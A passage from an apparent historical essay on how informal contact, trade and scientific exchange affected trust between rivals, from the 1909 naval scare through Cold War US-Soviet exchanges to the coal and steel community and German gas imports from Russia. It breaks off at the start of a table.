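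In *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, Seligmann examined the reports that Germany was building warships early and found that many were accurate. The British politician David Lloyd George had dismissed them as contractors' gossip, and several historians have since suspected that the Admiralty had little evidence or exaggerated it to get more ships. Britain had no secret service until late 1909, and the navy had only £500 a year for secret work. It relied on published material, visits by the naval attaché (the officer posted to the embassy in Berlin) and people in business.

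| What the British learned | How they learned it | Was it a by-product of ordinary contact? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size of the German fleet | Navy laws and parliamentary debates | No, Germany published it |
| Expansion of Krupp's gun works | Factory tours for foreign officers, and a British competitor | Partly |
| Krupp's purchase of a 4,000-ton forging press | Krupp ordered it from a Sheffield firm | Probably |
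| Krupp's unusually large nickel purchases | The British arms company Vickers heard of them through its business | Yes |
| Early work on a battleship at Danzig | A Vickers executive inspected the yard from the ice outside, for the Admiralty | No, this was spying |

In October 1908 the newspaper *Berliner Tageblatt* reported that the navy had already assigned two battleship orders that were not due until the following April. The attaché confirmed it. In March 1909 Tirpitz admitted to the German parliament that he had promised two contracts early, saying he did so to get a better price. He added that the yards would receive no money before parliament voted it, and that he expected the ships at the normal time.

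Since the previous August, the Admiralty had known of a harmless reason for German yards to start ships early. Philip Dumas, the departing attaché, later wrote that he had told his superiors then that the yards were doing so to keep their men employed during a slump. Sir John Fisher, the head of the navy, gave much the same explanation in a letter ten days after they spoke. But Tirpitz had previously denied ordering ships in advance, so his assurances now counted for little, and Fisher wanted "a large margin against lying". When the Danzig yard turned away the new attaché, he took the refusal as a sign that it had something to hide.

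British officials correctly believed that work had begun early, but they were wrong to expect it to finish early. German yards still took 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship. The navy kept changing designs and was slow to inspect parts, and the combine that made nearly all its armour, which had no real competitor, often delivered late. Visitors on a short tour could see new workshops and cranes but not late deliveries of armour. Someone who had worked in a German yard for years might have known about the delays, so closer contact could conceivably have corrected the mistake.

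The people best placed to observe an arms industry tend to have a financial interest in it. H. H. Mulliner, who warned the government about Krupp's growth in 1906, managed a British gunmaker that would profit from new orders. The Admiralty distrusted him for that reason. But it relied on Trevor Dawson, whose company, Vickers, also built weapons. Seligmann presumes that it trusted Dawson because he was a former naval officer.

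Seligmann makes a strong case that the officials were sincere. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had built his career on cutting defence spending, yet he threatened to resign unless he got the ships. If the officials were sincere, the scare resembles the false alarm in the trust model, in which noise cancels the benefit of seeing what a rival is doing. The scare helps explain why Britain ordered so many ships in 1909, but not why there was a race. Tirpitz wanted a fleet strong enough to put pressure on Britain, and Britain wanted clear superiority, so they would have been in conflict even with perfect knowledge of each other's shipyards.

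### Talks on exchanging naval information

After the scare, both governments considered sharing more information with each other. When a member of Parliament asked in March 1910 for the tonnage, speed and armament of German armoured ships from the 1908 and 1909 programmes, the British government still had no official information to give him (Hansard, 1910).

In August 1910 a new British attaché, Hugh Watson, arrived in Berlin and began recommending an agreement on exchanging information to every senior officer he met. The Foreign Office reprimanded him for meddling in politics and the Admiralty disowned him, as Seligmann recounts in *Pulling Away from the Precipice* (2024). Even so, that December the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, called an open exchange of views the best way to remove distrust. By April 1911 the two governments had agreed in principle to exchange information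 on their progress in shipbuilding, as the Evening Post reported in *Germany and Britain* (1911).

William Peel, a sceptical member of Parliament, asked what use an exchange of naval information would be when Bethmann Hollweg had refused to limit armaments. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, answered that it could lead to lower spending if it removed distrust (Hansard, 1911). Two weeks later Peel asked whether the exchange would take place before or after Parliament received the navy's budget, and the government would not say (Hansard, 1911). An exchange before the budget could stop Britain from ordering ships against an imaginary threat, but it would also give each side a chance to order more ships than the other. An exchange afterwards would come too late to change that year's orders.

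Churchill told Parliament in April 1912 that negotiations were still in progress (Hansard, 1912), but they produced no lasting agreement. One reason was that Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, the German foreign minister, had used the naval talks to try to draw Britain away from France and Russia, as Bolen (1949) found in *Kiderlen's Policy in Anglo-German Naval Conversations, 1909-1912*. Another was the crisis of summer 1911, when Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir and anti-British feeling surged in Germany. The exchange was meant to create trust but needed some trust to begin, a problem similar to the later deadlock between American and Chinese officials.

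### Scholars in 1914

On 1 August 1914, three days before Britain declared war, a group of British scholars, including the physicist J. J. Thomson, protested in *The Times* that war with Germany on behalf of Serbia and Russia would be a sin against civilisation. They said they had learned from German colleagues.

On 4 October 1914, 93 prominent German scientists, scholars and artists published an appeal "To the Civilised World", now known as the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three. The signatories included the physicists Max Planck and Wilhelm Röntgen and the chemist Fritz Haber. They denied that Germany had caused the war, that it had wrongfully violated Belgium's neutrality and that its troops had brutalised the Belgian city of Louvain. In fact, German soldiers had killed civilians there and burned the university library. The manifesto also defended German militarism as the protector of German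 culture. More than a hundred British scholars published a reply later that month. Albert Einstein was one of the few people in Germany who signed a counter-appeal for European unity.

The manifesto shows that scholarly ties did little to protect shared standards of evidence once the two countries were at war. Many signatories had international reputations and used them to support claims they had not checked, some without reading the text. Because the manifesto came after the fighting had begun, it can't show whether those ties had restrained anyone beforehand. Parliament abolished the German scholarships at Oxford in 1916. After the war, the main new international council for scientific research excluded Germany until 1926.

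### Why trade did not prevent the war

The outbreak of war in 1914 rules out the strongest version of the commercial peace, in which dense trade is enough to prevent war. Trade could still make war less likely. Gartzke and Lupu argue that scholars chose this case because it ended in war, and that a fair test would also include the crises that didn't.

Gartzke and Lupu examine Europe from 1871 to 1914. Britain, France, Germany and Russia had repeated crises over colonies and other matters, but none of these led to war between them. In the Agadir crisis, French lenders withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, the stock market fell and German financiers called for calm, which probably helped persuade Germany to back down. In the Balkans, where countries traded little with one another, disputes often led to war. Austria-Hungary had lost much of its trade with Serbia after refusing Serbian livestock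 in 1906, and the war of 1914 began between those two. It spread because Germany and Russia had committed themselves to these less interdependent allies, and each expected the other to back down, as had happened before. Gartzke and Lupu suggest that trade encouraged this confidence, since both sides knew how much damage a general war would do.

Gartzke and Lupu's argument explains where the war started and why earlier crises had ended peacefully better than the view that 1914 simply refutes the link between trade and peace. It is weaker on how the war spread. Germany and Russia had the largest trade of any pair in their 1913 figures, and Russia did 45 per cent of its trade with Germany, yet Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. Blaming the alliances leaves open why governments that valued this trade had chosen those alliances. The Balkan states also had more to fight over as the Ottoman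 Empire collapsed, which might explain their wars without reference to trade. Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge that they show a correlation and do not trace what leaders were thinking. Their argument also does not explain the naval race between Britain and Germany, which were highly interdependent.

Copeland uses his trade expectations theory to argue that German leaders feared their rivals would shut Germany out of trade, which made war more attractive. Germany needed more and more imported food and raw materials, while France and Russia protected their markets and some British politicians campaigned for tariffs favouring the empire. This fear could explain why a trading nation wanted a large navy, and why Germany's war aims in September 1914 included a customs union in central Europe. But German exports were still growing and reaching more markets, so Copeland's argument depends on showing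 that leaders expected this to end. The fear is also harder to find in the decisions of July 1914, which were driven largely by the wish to save Austria-Hungary and by the growth of Russia's army. A reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for international historians, agreed that worries about market access can lead to conflict but questioned both Copeland's theory and his research design.

Mulligan (2026), in *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*, puts more weight on a series of political choices. Leaders who did not want a general war built up their forces, fought colonial wars and issued ultimatums, and others responded with military measures of their own, until economic ties themselves became militarised. This account is consistent with the British plans for economic warfare, and it doesn't assume that anyone expected trade to collapse.

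In July 1914 German leaders most needed to know whether Russia would fight for Serbia, and Russian leaders needed to know whether Germany would really back Austria-Hungary. Each side had reason to think the other was bluffing. Merchants who knew the price of Russian grain or German machinery could not have answered either question, because both depended on decisions that a few ministers, generals and monarchs had not yet made.

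## Scientific and cultural exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union

The United States and the Soviet Union traded little during the Cold War, so neither had much commerce to lose in a conflict. But for more than thirty years they exchanged scientists, students, orchestras and exhibitions. Their rivalry is therefore close to a test of scientific and cultural ties alone. It also prompted the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to present Western leaders with an unusually ambitious case for openness.

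### Niels Bohr's open world

Bohr escaped from German-occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England that the British and Americans were building an atomic bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr knew several Soviet physicists well and didn't expect the wartime alliance to survive the peace. Bohr wanted the American president to approach Stalin about the bomb while their countries were still allies, to head off an arms race.

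In the spring of 1944 the Soviet embassy in London gave Bohr a letter from the physicist Pyotr Kapitza, inviting him to work in Russia. Bohr concluded that the Soviet Union was interested in practical nuclear problems. This is a very small example of organic transparency, since Bohr learned something about a future rival's research from a colleague's friendly letter. But the letter came through an embassy, so it may also have been an official approach.

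Bohr's meeting with Churchill went badly. Churchill started arguing with his own scientific adviser, and Bohr hardly spoke. In August, Roosevelt listened to Bohr at length and encouraged him. But when Roosevelt and Churchill met the next month at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb and asked that Bohr be watched closely. Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr, who had proposed approaching Stalin privately, not making a public announcement.

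Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes parts of the memoranda he had given to American leaders. He expected bomb materials to become easy enough to make that any large industrial country could produce them. An agreement to control them would work, he argued, only if scientific findings were open to everyone and inspectors could examine every major technical enterprise, including military ones. No government would allow that without trusting the others, and Bohr thought secrecy was destroying trust, because people cut off from one another formed a distorted picture of each other's motives. He therefore thought that governments trying to agree on controls first were asking for extreme concessions at a time of deep distrust. By 1950 several years of talks at the United Nations had failed, which he took as confirmation.

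He proposed that the countries leading in nuclear technology offer full mutual openness, since they had the most valuable information to give. He thought the offer would do some good even if the other side refused, because a refusal would look like an admission that its cause could not stand scrutiny. He had also warned in 1945 that delay was dangerous, because an offer might look like coercion if preparations for an arms race were already far advanced.

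Bohr's proposal for openness went well beyond organic transparency because it included a right to inspect as well as free travel and exchange. His argument is weakest on the risks of openness for the weaker side. The Soviet Union had only just tested its first bomb, and it later refused Eisenhower's Open Skies flights for fear that they would reveal targets. Bohr granted that openness would require more of countries that had developed "in temporary seclusion", but he offered them help with the change and only a general promise of common security. Oppenheimer admired the plan but knew of nothing about Stalin that gave "any shred of hope" that it would have worked. In the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025), Ole Wæver applies Bohr's analysis to AI and other technologies. He argues that openness may make some technologies safer and others more dangerous,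 so each needs its own assessment.

### How much contact there was

Only 43 American tourists visited the Soviet Union in 1953, the year Stalin died. In January 1958 the two governments signed an agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchanges, known as the Lacy-Zarubin agreement after its negotiators, and they renewed it every few years. According to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), Moscow prioritized technology, while Washington wanted to reach Soviet citizens with American culture and information, and often withheld approval of technical visits as leverage.

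The figures below come from the National Research Council and from Byrnes (1976), in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*.

| Kind of contact | Americans in the Soviet Union | Soviet citizens in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Tourists in the first four years of the agreements | About 35,000 | About 1,200 |
| Graduate students and young scholars, from 1974 | At least 40 a year | At least 40 a year |
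| Exchanges between the academies of sciences, at their peak in the mid-1970s | 167 person-months a year | 167 person-months a year |

At its peak, the exchange between the academies was equivalent to about 14 scientists from each country working in the other at any one time. Exhibitions reached far more people. The American exhibition in Moscow in 1959 drew 2.7 million visitors, who took 70 per cent of the books on display, and the Soviet exhibition in New York that year drew more than a million.

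Richmond (2003) reports in *Cultural Exchange and the Cold War* that about 50,000 Soviet citizens visited the United States on exchanges between 1958 and 1988. That is fewer than 2,000 a year from a country of more than 200 million people. Richmond nevertheless argued that these visitors "came, saw, and were conquered", and that Soviet contact with the West brought about the collapse of Communism. If so, exchanges ended the rivalry by changing the Soviet Union. This is a much larger claim than saying that exchanges helped two hostile governments trust each other.

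Byrnes, who took part in the exchanges, found that the number of participants rose and fell about two years after political relations did. American participation in 1971 was the second lowest on record, although the easing of tension known as détente had begun in 1969. He concluded that the exchanges reflected the major changes in relations rather than directly affecting them. His figures are good evidence against the idea that more visits produced better relations, but they can't show whether a few well-connected visitors influenced their government.

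Americans learned mostly about basic research from the exchanges. In 1977 a panel reviewed the American academy's programme and surveyed more than a hundred participants. The panel thought the Americans had probably taught more than they had learned, but it valued the chance to keep abreast of Soviet science. One aim it listed was a continuing awareness of Soviet scientific capabilities and of how Moscow divided its resources between fields, which comes close to an official statement of the case for organic transparency.

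Some private meetings dealt directly with weapons. The Pugwash Conferences began in July 1957, when 22 people from ten countries, nearly all of them scientists, met at the businessman Cyrus Eaton's summer home in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. By 1974, about a thousand scientists had attended. From 1960 the Dartmouth Conferences brought together 30 to 50 Soviet and American intellectual leaders for about a week at a time. Politics often intruded. In 1961 Soviet nuclear testing almost wrecked a Pugwash meeting in Vermont at which Soviet scientists were proposing complete disarmament.

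The two academies later set up their own arms control talks. The American academy suspended joint workshops in 1980 because the Soviet government had exiled the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov to Gorky. But it exempted the planned arms control talks, which began in January 1982.

### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

In the 1960s both countries were developing anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Some American scientists thought these defences would make both sides less safe. The cheapest way to overcome them was to build more warheads, which would speed up the arms race. The defences would also work better against the weakened retaliation of a country that had already been hit than against a full attack, so each side would have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

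The Americans put this argument to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and in smaller meetings that grew out of it. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* examines the evidence for their influence, much of it collected by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. The head of the Soviet delegation appears to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped to persuade their government, according to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics*. In 1983 Soviet scientists wrote that American physicists had played key roles in persuading senior Soviet colleagues, according to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* in Physics Today.

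The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defensive systems, and the two governments cut this to one in 1974. Soviet leaders had heard the argument against missile defence from American officials as well as from scientists. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann recalled that the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had raised it with the Soviet premier at their summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967. Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. Soviet advisers may already have decided that missile defence would not work, in which case their leaders gave up little to get an agreement they wanted. Or, as Evangelista believes, enough optimism about missile defence remained that the scientists' warnings made the difference.

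Even if Evangelista is right, organic transparency played little part. Rani found no evidence that the governments used Pugwash to share their plans or capabilities. American scientists had passed on an argument about what missile defences would do, whichever country built them. Trust still mattered, because a Soviet physicist had to believe that Americans who advised against defences were not trying to trick him. Repeated meetings helped build that trust, but Rani doubts that it spread to government officials.

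The treaty also did little to slow the arms race directly. The Soviet stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, nearly three decades after the first Pugwash meeting. Rani thinks the treaty helped mainly by improving relations and making later agreements easier to negotiate.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where the two sides could not agree on how to check for cheating. American opponents of a wider ban claimed the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavern, while Moscow was deeply suspicious of the many inspections Washington demanded. When the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, the Reagan administration did not stop American ones.

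Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*, describe how private scientists bypassed this deadlock. In October 1985 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a close adviser to Gorbachev, attended a conference in Copenhagen for the centenary of Bohr's birth. He proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, and Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, offered to look for Western backers. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed joint seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend and signed.

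American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. They placed the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from noise at the surface. They also recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, because small explosions stand out better there. In 1979 instruments in Norway had picked up a half-kiloton Soviet test, about a thirtieth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The test showed up as a sharp spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz, even though the signal from a distant earthquake filled the lower frequencies. The teams set off chemical explosions near the test sites to learn how well the rock under them carried vibrations. Soviet seismologists began work in Nevada two years after the Americans arrived in Kazakhstan.

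The project had a quick effect in Washington. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. The Senate did not agree to a moratorium until 1992. In 1996 negotiators completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it is still not in force.

The Americans had come to Kazakhstan to take measurements, so their stations were a form of verification, although no treaty required them. The people and the introductions came through organic contact. Velikhov had been discussing arms control with American physicists for several years and could vouch for them to a Soviet government that distrusted inspectors.

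Velikhov then arranged visits to other secret sites. In 1987 members of Congress, scientists and journalists toured an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the US government said violated the ABM Treaty. They saw that it was an early-warning radar, unsuited to directing missile defences in battle, but the treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the country. Two years later the Soviet government admitted the violation and began to demolish the radar. At Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, where a Pentagon publication had described a secret counterpart to Reagan's space-based missile defences, visitors found only low-powered lasers. The operators said they had never detected a reflection, even from a satellite fitted with a special reflector. The Pentagon, like the British Admiralty in 1909, had seen real activity and overestimated what it could produce.

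American arms control negotiators had refused to discuss nuclear cruise missiles at sea, arguing that nobody could tell them from conventional ones without intrusive inspections. In July 1989 Velikhov's scientists tested this claim on a borrowed Soviet warship carrying a nuclear cruise missile. Using an instrument on a helicopter 70 metres away, they detected neutrons from the warhead. They later revealed that the Soviet Union had already flown the instrument over American ships.

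### Scientists, Gorbachev and American pressure

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to study Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. He concluded that contacts across the Cold War divide were at times crucial because they gave Soviet moderates information and ideas. However, he told an interviewer in 1994 that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*).

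Many observers credit Reagan's pressure instead. Abrams (2001), in a review of Evangelista's book, called this explanation conservative mythology. Pressure and a weak economy probably made Soviet leaders more willing to change course. But Moscow could have responded to Reagan's missile defence plan by building its own. A committee of Soviet scientists under Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet space research institute, recommended much cheaper countermeasures instead. Economic strain would have made that advice attractive, but someone still had to show that the cheaper response would work.

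Sakharov may also have influenced policy. After his release from exile in December 1986, he argued publicly that Reagan's missile defences would never be militarily significant, so Gorbachev should stop making nuclear cuts conditional on limits to those defences. The leadership adopted this view two weeks later, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*. The interval was so short that the leadership may already have been moving toward this decision.

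Gorbachev's role is the hardest to separate from the scientists'. Soviet and American scientists had been meeting since 1957, but the visits to secret sites began only after he took power. Von Hippel and his co-authors, who had reason to emphasize their own contribution, credit him with ending the Cold War and say that they and many others helped. Years of contact had produced workable proposals and people who could carry them out, but a leader had to be willing to use them.

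### The biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and producing biological weapons. At the same time, it was starting a massive expansion of its own programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The programme dated from the 1920s and continued in Russia at least into the 1990s. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas trace its civilian and military branches, which employed as many as 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992. Much of the work after 1972 took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed as civilian.

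These scientists belonged to a research community that Western colleagues respected and visited. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist who became a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had urged the leadership to use the new molecular biology for weapons. The academies' first exchange agreement, in 1959, provided for American specialists in microbiology and epidemiology to spend a month at Soviet institutes. Pugwash also held sessions on biological warfare. According to Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb*, Millionshchikov listed the ban in 1972 among the treaties that Pugwash discussions had contributed to.

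Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, became its first defector when he escaped to Britain in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992. According to Zilinskas, many people outside the security services learned of the programme only in 1994, when a British newspaper published Pasechnik's story. The programme's true scale therefore stayed hidden from Western governments for 17 years after the ban, and from much of the public for 22.

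According to a paper from the National Defense University, Soviet scientists at Biopreparat learned about some of the programme's secret plans informally, from military colleagues they worked or relaxed with. Foreign visitors did not have this access to military staff.

Any kind of transparency is hard to achieve in biology, because research on vaccines and on weapons can involve the same organisms and equipment, and neither needs anything as conspicuous as a plutonium reactor. The convention also had no inspectors, so the episode doesn't show that verification would have worked better. Pasechnik defected during a working trip to Paris, so contact with the West at least gave him the opportunity. But he exposed the programme deliberately and at personal risk, so this was not organic transparency.

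The timing is more damaging to the case for scientific contact. Velikhov was showing Americans the radar, the lasers and even a closed city that made plutonium while Biopreparat was still developing biological weapons. His guests could easily have concluded that the Soviet Union no longer had much to hide.

### Exchanges as a way to acquire technology

Many Americans worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much. In a poll published in December 1963, 69 per cent approved of exchanging young scholars, but only 34 per cent approved of exchanging scientists and engineers. The worry had some basis, since Richmond notes that the Soviet visitors included "more than a few KGB officers".

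In 1982 a panel of the American academy found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it useful to its military, but that universities and open scientific communication accounted for an insignificant part of the loss. Moscow had sometimes abused the academies' exchanges by assigning participants to collect information outside their agreed fields. Even so, the panel thought the United States would gain more security by staying ahead in research than by keeping its research secret, since controls would also slow American scientists.

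The U.S. government was already refusing some visas and barring Soviet visitors from certain laboratories. American hosts objected, with little success, that the United States would gain from the visits because their work was already published while the Soviet research was largely unknown. If they were right, the trade-off between transparency and security depends on which country starts out more open, since a country that already publishes most of its science gives away less by admitting a visitor than a secretive country does. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, considered the exchanges a danger to national security and wanted a committee to assess their risks. It did not call for ending them, and it thought American specialists benefited from experiencing some of Soviet life.

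### Inside the weapons laboratories

Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories began working together shortly before the Soviet Union dissolved. In 1988 the governments arranged for each side to measure the power of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. In early 1992 the directors of the main American and Russian weapons laboratories toured each other's closed facilities, and from 1994 the laboratories worked together to protect Russia's plutonium and enriched uranium from theft.

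Private groups also brought weapons scientists together in workshops between 1990 and 1993. At one in Washington in October 1991, the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that the Soviet Union dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The resulting agreement used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads. Between 1993 and 2013 it supplied roughly half the fuel for American nuclear power stations and earned Russia about $17 billion. Scientific contact led to a trade deal that helped reduce the material available for weapons, although Russia's need for money also gave it a strong reason to agree.

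The order in which trust and access developed varied by episode. In 1986 some trust came first, because Velikhov already knew American physicists when he asked his government to admit seismologists. But earlier scientists had built trust at Pugwash for decades without gaining access to a Soviet test site. In 1988 the two governments sent weapons scientists to each other's test sites before most of them had met. Working side by side, the scientists formed relationships that later projects could draw on. In both cases political decisions opened the sites, and personal trust mostly affected what the scientists could do there.

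Access remained limited even after 1991. In 1992 the US Department of Energy questioned the value of checking that Russia had dismantled particular warheads when no outsider knew how many the Soviet Union had built. The American physicist Steve Fetter had shown how to estimate a reactor's total plutonium output from changes in trace elements in its graphite. An American laboratory tested the method and found it accurate, but no arms control agreement has used it. At the end of 2014, after the seizure of Crimea had badly damaged its relations with the West, Russia stopped most of the joint work on protecting nuclear material, although some of the scientists had worked together for twenty years.

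## Germany's coal and steel pact with France and its gas trade with Russia

Twice after 1945, West Germany tied its economy to a country that German armies had recently invaded. In 1951 it agreed to put its coal and steel industries under a common authority with France, and in 1970 it agreed to buy natural gas from the Soviet Union. France and Germany are now such close allies that war between them is hard to imagine. The gas trade grew for decades and then collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The two cases are easier to compare than most because both involve Germany, but Germany was the country France was trying to restrain through the pact, whereas it hoped to restrain Moscow through the gas trade.

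### Pooling coal and steel

In 1950 a country needed a great deal of steel, and coal to make it, to build tanks, guns and warships. The victorious Allies had capped West German steel output, but the United States wanted German industry to recover, so France could not expect the cap to last. On 9 May the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting all French and German coal and steel production under one authority that other countries could join. He said this would make war between the two "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible", a phrase the European Union still quotes in its account of its origins. Schuman also promised a different future for the regions that had long made munitions and had suffered most from them (CVCE, 1997).

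The following April, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951). It abolished customs duties, import quotas and subsidies for coal and steel within the six countries. A High Authority of nine people supervised the industries. Its members could not take instructions from any government, and no more than two could come from the same country. The Authority raised its own money through a levy on production, normally capped at 1 per cent.

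In a serious shortage, the six governments had to agree unanimously on how to share out coal and steel. If they could not agree, the Authority divided the supplies itself, regardless of where the coal came from. A German government therefore could not legally deprive French steelworks of fuel to put pressure on the French government.

The treaty also gave the Authority unusual powers to find out what firms were doing:

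| Subject | What the Authority could require |
|---|---|
| General information | Whatever it needed for its work, with checks on accuracy and fines of up to 1 per cent of annual turnover for false answers |
| Investment | Firms' plans in advance, on which it could give an opinion to the firm and its government |
| Prices | Publication of price lists and conditions of sale |

These powers had limits. The Authority had to keep business secrets, such as a firm's costs and its dealings with customers. It could not stop a firm from building a steelworks with its own money, but it could forbid the firm to use outside funds if the plan relied on subsidies or other help that the treaty banned. When British officials asked whether this was a way to hold back German steel, French officials replied that they did not mean to restrain capacity in any country.

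The Authority could not have told a French minister how many tanks West Germany was building, because it didn't follow steel into the factories that used it. But rearming on the scale of the 1930s would have required far more steel, and new furnaces and rolling mills take years to build. The Authority, which had French members, could have received the plans long before the first tank left a factory. The trust model requires warning early enough to respond to, and a visitor's impressions of a finished plant would come much later than the plans.

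Firms had a duty to disclose this information, so strictly speaking it was not organic transparency. It was closer to verification, although the treaty did not limit arms. The two were hard to separate in practice, because firms supplied the information to make a common market work, and competitors could learn from published price lists without inspecting anything.

A 1926 cartel shows why the duty mattered. Steelmakers in Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg formed it to set production quotas, and its members must have known a good deal about one another's output. But the cartel served the companies, did not have to give foreign governments any information, and did nothing to stop Hitler from rearming.

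### Ten million young people

In January 1963 President Charles de Gaulle and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer signed the Élysée Treaty. It committed their foreign and defence ministers to meet every three months, and it announced a joint office for youth exchanges. Corine Defrance and Ulrich Pfeil, in a history written for the Franco-German Youth Office, trace such exchanges back to 1946 in the French occupation zone. In the summer of 1951, more than 35,000 young people attended a camp on the banks of the Rhine.

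De Gaulle told Adenauer that he wanted to send a million young people in each direction. The Franco-German Youth Office (FGYO) had reached a million participants by 1967. By the end of the 1970s, 60 per cent of participants over 16 were apprentices or young workers, so the exchanges reached well beyond the educated elite. The Office's *What does the FGYO do?* puts the total so far at more than 10 million participants and the 2024 budget at about €35 million.

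In roughly its first four years, the programme had about twenty times as many participants as the United States had Soviet exchange visitors in three decades. If contact makes people less hostile to a former enemy, it had a much better chance of doing so in this programme.

But the exchanges came too late to explain the political settlement. By 1963 France and West Germany had been military allies for eight years. Participants also had little opportunity to learn about weapons, so any effect must have come through mutual regard rather than information. That effect is hard to measure. Defrance and Pfeil cite the historian Jean-François Sirinelli, who thought that a generation with no memory of the war was readier to accept reconciliation. Attitudes might therefore have improved anyway, though the exchanges probably made it harder for later politicians to revive the old hostility.

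### Other reasons for peace with France

American troops stayed in West Germany throughout the Cold War, so France did not have to rely on German goodwill. The division of Germany had left West Germany with a population not much larger than France's. Both countries feared the Soviet Union. Both were also democracies, a factor that researchers have to account for in statistical studies of war.

In 1954 these outside conditions seem to have mattered more than coal and steel. The common market for both products had been open for over a year when the French parliament rejected a treaty that would have put German soldiers into a European army. Some deputies mainly objected to losing control of French forces, but many feared German rearmament, so access to information about German steel had not created enough trust on its own. By the end of the year, parliament had accepted a different plan, in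 which West Germany would join NATO, the American-led alliance, and promise not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Britain promised to keep troops on the continent.

West Germany then built an army of nearly half a million, and France did not build up its forces to match. Arming did not slow, but the two countries were no longer arming against each other. France could tolerate a strong German army because that army was part of an alliance and was directed against the Soviet bloc.

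German reunification in 1990 and the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 tested some of these explanations. If a shared enemy and a divided Germany had been keeping the peace, France should have begun to prepare for conflict. President François Mitterrand was uneasy about reunification, but he pressed for closer European integration, including a common currency, instead of a military build-up. This suggests that the relationship no longer depended on the conditions in which it began. It doesn't show how much European institutions contributed, because American protection and democracy were still in place.

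The coal and steel community probably made a narrower contribution. It gave France a replacement for the Allied controls on German heavy industry, which were ending, and Germany could accept it because the same rules applied to France.

### From pipes to Nord Stream

The gas trade with Moscow began as a business proposal. *Energy Diplomacy* (Bösch, 2014) uses West German government files to show that companies were already negotiating in the summer of 1969, before Willy Brandt became chancellor. Bavaria, which had high energy prices, was particularly keen. In February 1970 the two sides signed a deal in Essen under which the Soviet Union would deliver 3 billion cubic metres of gas a year for twenty years and German firms would supply 1.2 billion marks' worth of steel pipe. The gas began to flow in 1973.

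Brandt made the deal part of Ostpolitik, his policy of improving relations with the Communist east. The slogan at the time was "change through rapprochement". New Eastern Europe (2022) applies the label "change through trade" (*Wandel durch Handel*) to Brandt's gas policy. The idea became more ambitious after the Cold War. Bros, Mitrova and Westphal write in *German-Russian Gas Relations* (2017) that German politicians hoped interdependence would lead Russia to gradually adopt European norms and values.

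Helmut Schmidt, Brandt's successor, had more modest hopes. Weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, he supported talks on a much larger gas deal. He told President Jimmy Carter that "those engaging in trade with each other do not shoot at one another". He also argued that if the Soviet Union developed its own energy, it would be less interested in other countries' supplies.

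The Reagan administration warned that Moscow would use the gas to pressure West Germany. German officials answered that they had limited the Soviet share to 30 per cent and tripled their underground storage. The same pipes also served neighbouring countries, so Moscow could not easily cut off Germany alone. In private, though, officials saw the dependence as a problem, and they thought only a Soviet invasion of Poland would end the contracts.

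The Soviet or Russian share of German gas imports changed as follows:

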